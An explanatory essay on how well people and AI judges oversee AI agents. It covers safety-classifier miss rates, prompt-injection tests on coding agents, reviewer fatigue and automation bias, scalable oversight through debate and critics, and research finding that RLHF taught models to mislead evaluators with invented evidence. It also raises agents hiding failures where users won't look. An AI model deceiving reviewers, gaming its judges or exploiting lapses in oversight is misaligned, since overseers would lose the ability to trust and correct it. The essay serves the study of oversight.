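The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic could have caught more dangerous actions by using only the filter, but it would also have blocked about one harmless action in 12. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate for cases like these could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

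Outside tests give very different miss rates. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases for two weeks, and Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after it made improvements. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites external testing in which the classifier missed as many as 81% of dangerous actions and 36.8% of actions were outside its scope. Each test used its own selection of difficult cases, so none of these figures is the miss rate in everyday use, but they show that the 89% from one experiment doesn't apply to the classifier in general.

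OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automatic reviewer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. With OpenAI's reviewer on, 5.8% of 720 attacks succeeded, compared with 19% when the agent had full access. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models without the classifier, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves. These tests had no human reviewers, and OpenAI has since updated its automatic reviewer.

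When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 mistaken blocks, so a user who gets this request after an hour should probably take it seriously. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the software ends the process.

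In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully read every request. After the August study, it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on).

This advice is hard to reconcile with a study in which people caught 14% of dangerous commands, unless people review much better when they know the stakes are high, which may well be true. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied said they adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task and the consequences of an action. The engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode only for his most sensitive work, so he has fewer prompts to read and a reason to read them. But Anthropic's experiment didn't test careful review of a few important actions, and people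 may overstate how careful they are.

Someone who leaves auto mode also replaces the classifier's check with their own. For a change to a live database, having both would be safer, so that the classifier blocks what it recognises and a person approves whatever remains. Some teams already combine automatic and human checks in this way. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, keep deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

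## Why does human review weaken as volume grows, and what helps?

An engineer who turns off auto mode for one change to a live database has only that change to review and a good reason to pay attention. Most reviewers work through a queue, and how well they review it depends on how fast it fills and how hours of routine cases affect their attention.

### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on an average case, so she can finish 12 an hour. If ten arrive each hour, she seems to have some slack. But cases don't arrive evenly, and some take much longer than others, so she still falls behind whenever several come at once. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average time between a case's arrival and her decision is:

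average time in hours = 1 / (cases she can finish per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

| Arrivals per hour | Average time until a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 1 hour | 11 |
| 11.5 | 2 hours | 23 |
| 13 | keeps growing | keeps growing |

When arrivals rise by only 15%, from 10 an hour to 11.5, the average case takes four times as long. At 13 an hour the formula no longer applies, because she falls behind by one case every hour. After a 40-hour week she has a backlog of about 40, which keeps growing as long as cases arrive at that rate.

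She can catch up by giving each case less attention. At four minutes each, she can finish 15 an hour, and the average time returns to half an hour. A manager who watches only the queue will think the problem is over.

Patent review seems to weaken in a similar way when examiners have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on promotions that reduced the hours examiners had for each application. After these promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

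Naito expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs, and C is the total time reviewers have. If V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year, hiring only delays the point at which it exceeds C. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3), and permanently cutting the work by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left. These figures come from assumed growth rates, and Naito hasn't calibrated them against a real institution. They also suit a patent office, where anyone can apply, better than a software company, which can decide how much code its agents write.

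### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked engineers there to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each of them merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

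The company's total more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The company made up much of the difference with automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
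| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before, but the total number of pull requests grew much faster. If the percentages cover the same period as the growth in volume, then for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, 11 of which got no human review, it now produces about 310, of which about 99 get none.

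He and colleagues found no clear sign that more bad code was getting through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. They also describe the share of pull requests that were merged as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that people or software turned down, or that authors abandoned, therefore rose from 9% to 15%, which doesn't suggest that reviewers were approving everything.

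The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. The damage may also take longer to appear, since somebody has to notice a fault before they can undo it. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss security incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Their results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality at this company, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, but they don't show that the lost reviews were useless.

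Open-source projects have changed in a similar way. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI in public. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026 they were writing less than half as many comments per line of code, whether or not AI had helped write it.

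This may not mean that reviewers were making less effort. The typical regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code as in early 2024. Reviewers who wrote the same number of comments as before would therefore have written about a third as many per line, which is close to what Bodkin and colleagues found. The code still got less scrutiny, and the reason for that hardly matters if a fault is in a line nobody discussed.

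Other studies of open-source projects disagree about how closely people check AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help were closed without explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four out of five coding agents drew more comments than those written by people, even though projects merged the agents' requests faster. A study by He and colleagues also found slightly more human comments on AI-written code than on other code by the same author. So people don't always skim AI-written code, but there is now so much of it that the usual amount of reviewing covers a smaller share.

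### Missing what is rare

People tend to miss rare things even when they have enough time to look. Psychologists usually study this by asking people to search pictures, such as X-rays of bags. In older experiments on vigilance, people watched for a signal that appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that a medical scan is different because it stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An approval prompt also stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on.

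People miss targets more often when they are rare. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem, since radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

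When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects before deciding that a bag is safe. They also want stronger evidence before they call something a target, and Caruso and colleagues regard this stricter standard as the main cause of the extra misses.

Wanting stronger evidence before blocking an action can even look like good judgment. If 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a suspicious reviewer who misses one of them and blocks 50 harmless actions makes 51 mistakes. A more relaxed reviewer who misses four harmful actions and blocks five harmless ones makes nine. The relaxed reviewer has the better record unless missing a harmful action counts as much worse than blocking a harmless one.

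Feedback can make this worse. When experimenters tell people after every picture whether they were right, people repeatedly hear that "nothing there" was correct and become more reluctant to report a target. In a road-hazard task that Caruso and colleagues describe, people missed more of the rare hazards only when they got this feedback. A programmer who approves many commands without anything going wrong may similarly become more reluctant to block one. That would fit the behavior of the testers in Anthropic's study who blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. The comparison with pictures is imperfect, though, because someone can look straight at a dangerous command without understanding it.

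Offering rewards helps a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. It affects even people who have plenty of time, because the system's answer changes where they look and what they expect to find. For example, someone who sees "no security problems" above a block of code is likely to read the code differently.

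Overreliance is hard to unlearn because most of the experience that produces it is good. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes people relying on a system more and more as it keeps giving satisfactory answers, while severe failures are too rare to correct the habit. Suppose a reviewer has accepted 200 recommendations and seen no failures. By a rule of thumb for audits that find no failures, she can be fairly confident that the system is wrong less than 1.5% of the time. But that conclusion holds only for cases like those 200, and only if she would have noticed any failures. She may have missed some, because she checked less carefully as her trust grew.

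Asking the system to explain itself doesn't reliably improve human review, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Kasneci and Kasneci cite several experiments in which people accepted wrong recommendations despite the accompanying explanations.

Accountability seems to help more. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

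### Losing skill and losing track

Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators out of practice also applies to reviewers. They are left with the hardest part of the job, stepping in when a system that normally works fails in an unfamiliar way.

Reviewers can lose skill over years, as when a programmer stops writing code and gradually becomes worse at reading it. They can also lose, within an hour, their situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on and what it implies. A programmer who comes back from lunch to find that her agent has changed 30 files may be as skilled as she was that morning, but she no longer knows why the project looks the way it does.

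Shen and Tamkin tested part of this in 2026 with randomised experiments on developers who were learning a new programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI made the developers worse at understanding the concepts, reading the code and finding faults in it, and on average didn't save them much time. This is strong evidence about learning something new, but weaker evidence about whether experienced experts lose what they already know.

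Some people who build AI models say they have already stopped looking closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". This is one person's impression, but it concerns the people who are supposed to notice when a model's research goes wrong.

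### When a person and a model beat either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

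A little arithmetic shows why the better partner matters. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and a reviewer can overrule it. She corrects 40% of its wrong answers, but she also overrules 3% of its right ones:

| Out of 1,000 answers | AI is wrong 10% of the time | AI is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI's mistakes | 100 | 10 |
| Mistakes she corrects | 40 | 4 |
| Right answers she spoils | 27 | about 30 |
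| Mistakes that remain | 87 | about 36 |

The same reviewer improves the weaker system and makes the stronger one more than three times as error-prone. If e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors she corrects and s is the share of its right answers she spoils, she helps only if:

c × e > s × (1 − e)

A reviewer reduces errors only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils. When the system is wrong 10% of the time, the share of wrong outputs she corrects has to be more than nine times the share of correct outputs she spoils. When it is wrong 1% of the time, the first share has to be more than 99 times the second. So she has to choose her interventions much more carefully as the system improves, and she gets fewer mistakes to practise on.

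Making these choices takes expertise. A 2026 study cited by He and colleagues found that the ability to evaluate and debug AI-written code remains concentrated among experienced developers. It also helps if the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, such as which folder a colleague is using. If she has the same information and makes the same mistakes, she adds little. On Anthropic's approval prompts, for example, people caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed.

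The calculation weights every mistake equally, but in oversight some mistakes are usually worse than others. If the reviewer can only stop actions, her 30 unnecessary interventions cause delays rather than wrong answers. If letting a harmful action through is 100 times as bad as a delay, stopping four harmful actions far outweighs those 30 delays. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways for oversight to be effective. People can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either one alone. The third is the most demanding, and a person with a stop button can reduce harm without achieving it.

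### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people become less able to supervise agents the longer they do it.

Their argument begins with how much an agent produces. To judge a single step, its user has to remember the goal, the plan, and the earlier steps and their results, while also doing her own work. Most steps are fine, so she starts approving them quickly out of habit, and people don't easily switch from this to careful reasoning in the middle of a task. Because the agent does the work that would have kept her skills fresh, she also becomes less able to recognise a bad step over time, and relies more on the agent's account of what it is doing. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent might learn which failures its user is unlikely to inspect, and keep problems where she won't look.

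Each step is plausible, but little of the evidence comes from people who oversee agents. That evidence is mainly interviews, including those with the 17 developers described earlier, and developers' own complaints that the work is dull and hard to concentrate on. The evidence that thinking skills decline comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from chatbots. In one experiment, people who used a language model to write essays showed reduced brain connectivity. Mitchell and colleagues' examples of agents that hide failures show why agents are hard to supervise, but they aren't evidence that supervising agents makes people worse at it.

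Data from He and colleagues could fit a simpler explanation than loss of skill, which is that reviewers had to spread the same amount of attention over more code. They commented on as many pull requests as before and approved the rest without comment. But comment counts don't measure how perceptive reviewers were, so the data don't rule out a loss of skill. A better test would follow reviewers for a year, have a randomly chosen half regularly do the work without AI, and compare how many planted errors each half caught.

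Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and needs the user's permission while its plan is still unfolding. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. Some people do notice problems. In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted.

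So far, the evidence that large volumes and routine approvals weaken review is much stronger than the evidence that oversight permanently damages the reviewer. The remedy depends on the problem, since rebuilding lost skills takes months of practice, not just the break a tired reviewer needs.

### Europe's legal duty of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

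The duty doesn't apply yet. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, says that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to that date, and to August 2028 for some of them. McClune complains that nobody has said exactly how to comply or who the overseer should be. Bodkin and colleagues also note that the Act doesn't specify how much the overseer has to understand.

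Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, raised a more basic objection in 2022, when he examined policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable to use. For example, an agency can buy a risk score it knows is unreliable, assign a clerk to oversee it, and blame the clerk for its errors.

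General-purpose models may strengthen his objection. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human oversight of police AI relies on assumptions that don't hold for these models. A face-matching system is right or wrong about each match, so its users can learn how often it fails. A model's summary of a witness statement can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence is accurate, and an officer asked to check the summary has no agreed standard for doing so.

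The best reply to Green is that a company or agency can test whether its overseers are effective. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is. So before an agency relies on its clerk, it could slip 100 cases with known errors into her normal work. If she catches 80, she probably catches between 72% and 88% of errors like these. If she catches 15, the agency shouldn't rely on her approval to justify using the system. The test also works for summaries, because whoever removes a key fact from one knows what is missing.

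Green himself wanted agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, so the reply agrees with much of his case. But it doesn't fully answer his objection, because Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, and a company could meet that description on paper without measuring how many errors its overseers catch.

### Planting errors

Planted errors can improve review as well as measure it. Airport screening software already does this by sometimes inserting an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the officer spots it, the software immediately notifies them that it was a test.

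Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. In one round, a tenth of the 250 screens contained a T. In another, the researchers added 50 screens on which a T was much more common, and showed the students afterwards where it had been. With these extra screens, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, without a significant increase in false alarms, and searched about 8% longer before deciding that no T was there. It made little difference whether the extra screens came in one batch or were scattered through the round.

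Further experiments suggested that this works by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback alone. But when students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly at finding whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Planting commands that delete folders may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice an agent quietly copying customer data.

Planting harmful actions also takes up reviewers' time. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a company would have to add about 110 planted ones per 1,000 real actions to make harmful actions as common as one in ten. At five minutes per review, that adds more than nine hours of work to every 83. Results outside Becker and colleagues' laboratory task are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases improved detection no more than having two people read each scan. *Individual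 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also caused more false alarms.

Planted errors are therefore most clearly useful as a measurement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses one, her employer could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results against the reviewers they were meant to support.

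### Judging first, or judging twice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that a reviewer record her own decision before she sees the AI's recommendation, because this prevents anchoring, in which a person's judgment drifts towards the first answer she sees. It also leaves a record of how often she and the system disagree. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on wrong recommendations when they had to think before accepting them, though they seemed to dislike the systems that required this.

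The main drawback is time, because the reviewer has to do the whole review herself and the AI's recommendation no longer saves her any work. A company with an overflowing queue can't ask for this on every case, but it could on a few important ones. The method also requires a reviewer who can judge the case without help.

Having two people review each case doubles the number of reviews. If each reviewer misses 30% of the bad cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%, but in practice reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases. Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether a second reviewer reduces misses of rare targets at all.

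### Fewer cases, shorter shifts

Smaller caseloads are the easiest remedy to justify, because people need enough time to review each change properly. The patent examiners are the best evidence here, since their work got worse when they had less time for each application. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output.

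More time alone isn't enough, though. Experimenters have forced people to wait before answering, recorded them on video and shown them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at, but people still missed rare targets more often than common ones. A reviewer who expects every case to be harmless may spend only two minutes on each, even with ten available.

Limiting reviewers' caseloads also requires limiting how much arrives. Naito proposes scoring submissions by features that a computer can count, such as the number of pages and claims in a patent application, and capping the total that reviewers receive. This way, nobody has to judge the content before it is reviewed. Naito gives the example of handling the excess by making submitters wait, but acknowledges the ethical drawbacks, since some urgent and worthwhile applications would be delayed too. A software company could do something similar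 more easily by having its agents stop writing code when the review queue reaches a certain length.

Breaks and rotation are sensible but have less direct evidence behind them. If attention fades over a session, a fresh reviewer should do better. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts and regular work without AI to preserve skills, but they don't cite a trial of any of these with people who oversee agents. A reviewer who takes over halfway through a long task is alert but may not know what the agent has been doing, so rotation probably suits queues of separate cases better than a single agent that works for days.

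### Reviewing by stakes

Companies can also spend their reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most harm. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest letting low-risk actions run automatically, showing a person the evidence for medium-risk ones and asking her to confirm them, and requiring an independent check for the highest-risk ones.

Sending reviewers only the riskiest cases gives them more time for each and makes harmful cases less rare among those they see. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, two of them harmful, and a reviewer has 100 minutes. If she looks at everything, she has six seconds per action, and one in 500 is harmful. If software sends her only the 50 riskiest actions, and both harmful ones are among them, she has two minutes per action, and one in 25 is harmful. The research on rare targets suggests she would miss fewer harmful actions at that rate even without the extra time.

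No experiment here has tested the whole arrangement, but it rests on better evidence than most of the other remedies. Its weakness is that the reviewer never sees a harmful action that the software ranks as safe. Adding a few randomly chosen actions ranked low-risk to her queue would help reveal common ranking mistakes, but finding a rare one would take a great many such actions.

### Power to stop

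These measures help only if the reviewer can act on what she finds. McClune argues that AI systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them, because the model determines what counts as normal correction and can force the user to start over. Employers can discourage her too, so Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that work against scrutiny and ensure that whoever approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from the approval.

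Bodkin and colleagues propose giving independent auditors the power to stop AI research. The auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain how it works and why they made their main decisions, without help from AI. If none of them could answer an important question, the company would have to pause the work and any release that depended on it until one of them could.

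These audits are so far only a proposal. Mosier's experiment gives some reason to expect that people would check more carefully if they knew they might have to explain themselves. The audits would also catch a team that had approved every change without understanding any of them, which counting reviews can't do. But auditors can examine only a small sample, and they would face the same pressure as every other reviewer if a company produced ten times as much research without adding auditors.

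## Can other models do the judging, or help people do it?

An auditor who faces ten times as much research could have another model judge it for her or help her judge it herself. Having the model judge saves far more time, but then someone has to find out whether it judges well. If the model only helps, she still makes the decision, though she may end up simply agreeing with the model.

### Feedback without annotators

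With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons that people make in ordinary RLHF to train the reward model. The best-known early version is *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. People wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. A model answered provocative prompts, criticised its own answers using a principle and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. It then wrote pairs of answers, and a model picked the better one in each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning. Annotators no longer judged which answers were harmful, though they still judged which were helpful.

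Many developers now replace broad principles with rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own list of weighted criteria. Suppose the rubric for the question about red wine on a wool carpet gives 5 points for telling the user to blot, 3 for warning against hot water and 2 for suggesting a test on a hidden patch. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. An answer that leaves out only the warning earns 7 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.7 in reinforcement learning. Scoring with an automatic test is a special case in which the rubric has one criterion, whether the answer is correct.

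*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that rubrics make scores easier to interpret, because an engineer can see which criteria an answer failed. Rubrics can also improve training on problems that a program can already mark. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise bogus steps in a mathematical solution even if the final answer is right. It also describes a method that extracts criteria from web pages, so a person may not need to write the rubric.

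Some projects collect no new human judgments. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, includes a stage called RLHF, but the scores come from a public reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. People's labels influenced that reward model, and some of the labellers had consulted language models. The recipe also subtracts points for length to encourage concise answers.

### Checking a model judge

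To check a judge model, developers usually give it items that people have already labelled and count how often it agrees with them. The labels must be independent of the judge, which can be hard to arrange. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of model judges on teaching videos, a researcher set the reference scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's commentary. This could have biased the reference scores towards the AI's judgments. The team therefore also compared the AI with the average of ratings that 12 experts gave before seeing any of its output, excluding the highest and lowest ratings.

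In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another. But they also found that model judges can favour an answer because of its position or length, or because the judge wrote it.

Position bias is the easiest of these to test, because a developer can show the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first, the developer can record a tie. To detect a preference for long answers, the developer needs human choices on the same pairs, because a judge with that preference will pick the longer answer in either order. If people pick the longer answer 55% of the time and the judge picks it 70% of the time, the judge probably overvalues length. The developer can use the same comparison to test whether the judge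 overvalues answers written by its own model.

Even an unbiased judge can be unreliable on the cases that matter most. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a Google DeepMind model that searches the web and rates whether a sentence written by Gemini is accurate. The model rated 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual paid raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among several of them. Based on these averages alone, a company would use the model instead of the raters.

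The researchers also ran the model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. The numbers of mistakes in this table follow from their percentages:

| Model's confidence | Sentences | Model was right | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | about 111 |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 125 |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | about 236 |

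Nearly half of the mistakes were in the 280 sentences the model was least confident about. The raters' majority vote was right on 71.3% of those. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The other 125 mistakes are harder to fix because the model was confident and nobody reviewed them. Even if the raters had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

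Overoptimisation can also make a high agreement rate out of date. If one answer in 100 has an invented citation and the judge approves all such answers, it can still agree with people 99% of the time. Once training makes them more common, that figure no longer applies.

### Judging what one couldn't check alone

Suppose a model recommends an operation, and the person judging the recommendation isn't a surgeon. A second model could explain the risks to her, but she may not be able to check the explanation either. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. It is hard to study because somebody has to know the right answer in order to tell whether she judged correctly.

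Sandwiching is an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, then have the non-experts answer them with a model's help. They use the experts' answers only to grade the non-experts' answers. If the non-experts do nearly as well as the experts, the same kind of help might work on questions that no expert can answer.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran such a test and found that people who talked to a model did better on difficult questions than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The good results may have come partly from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest, which works only while people know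 things the model doesn't.

### Critics and debates

A model can help more actively as a critic, by pointing out faults in another model's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presents OpenAI's CriticGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, so the critic had known faults to find. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer of these than it did alone, but Jain and colleagues note that these teams didn't outperform the critic on its own.

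In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

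The researchers also tried a version with only one model, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The more capable this model was, the more often judges agreed with it, and the less accurate the judges became. An opponent helps because it can point out what the other side left out.

However, the judges in this experiment couldn't read the story, so the debaters could help them just by quoting it. According to Jain and colleagues, studies have found that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Many real cases meet that condition, but not those in which the judge has all the evidence and can't follow the reasoning.

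### More recent tests of assistance

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of their own. In one, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, before and after talking to an older OpenAI model. They knew the model was usually right, and its direct answers were correct on three of the four questions. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every direct answer.

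Half of these people had first read the model's arguments for both options, much like a very short debate. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

In the other experiment, 106 freelancers judged a model's answers to 48 questions and spent up to about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Accepting every answer would again have scored 75%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

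These experiments used models that are now old. A newer model might give better help, but its mistakes might also be harder to find.

Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of assistance on the sentences their model was least confident about, and got a better result by showing people less. Showing the model's verdict and reasoning helped people when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, so it brought no significant improvement overall. Showing people two opposing arguments, another short debate, made no difference.

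The exception was to show only the search results and the passages the model had selected from web pages:

| Accuracy of individual raters | No help | Search results and passages |
|---|---|---|
| When the model's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| When the model's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The second improvement is small enough to be chance, but the passages didn't make people worse. When several raters with this help voted on the uncertain sentences and the model decided the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. This is one of the few demonstrations on a realistic task that people can improve on a model that is better than they are.

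The benefit didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, now more practiced, individual unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The passages no longer made a significant difference, and showing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A company that uses such an assistant therefore needs to keep testing whether it still helps.

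### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

In all these experiments, people judged models that hadn't been trained against those judges. If people approve convincing answers, RLHF could teach a model to be convincing instead of right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program, and they weren't told whether it came from the model before or after RLHF.

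People approved more of the outputs after RLHF, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. They also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

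These are miss rates, though Wen and colleagues call them false positive rates because they count an approval as a positive.

After RLHF, the model's invented evidence was more believable, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Its programs were harder to read, so people relied more on running a few tests, which wrong programs often passed. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the RLHF model.

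In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found problems that make the result less convincing. In the story task, the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and its score didn't depend on the facts, so the main thing it could learn was to sound persuasive.

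Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas before it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to around chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The shortened stories therefore can't be the whole explanation.

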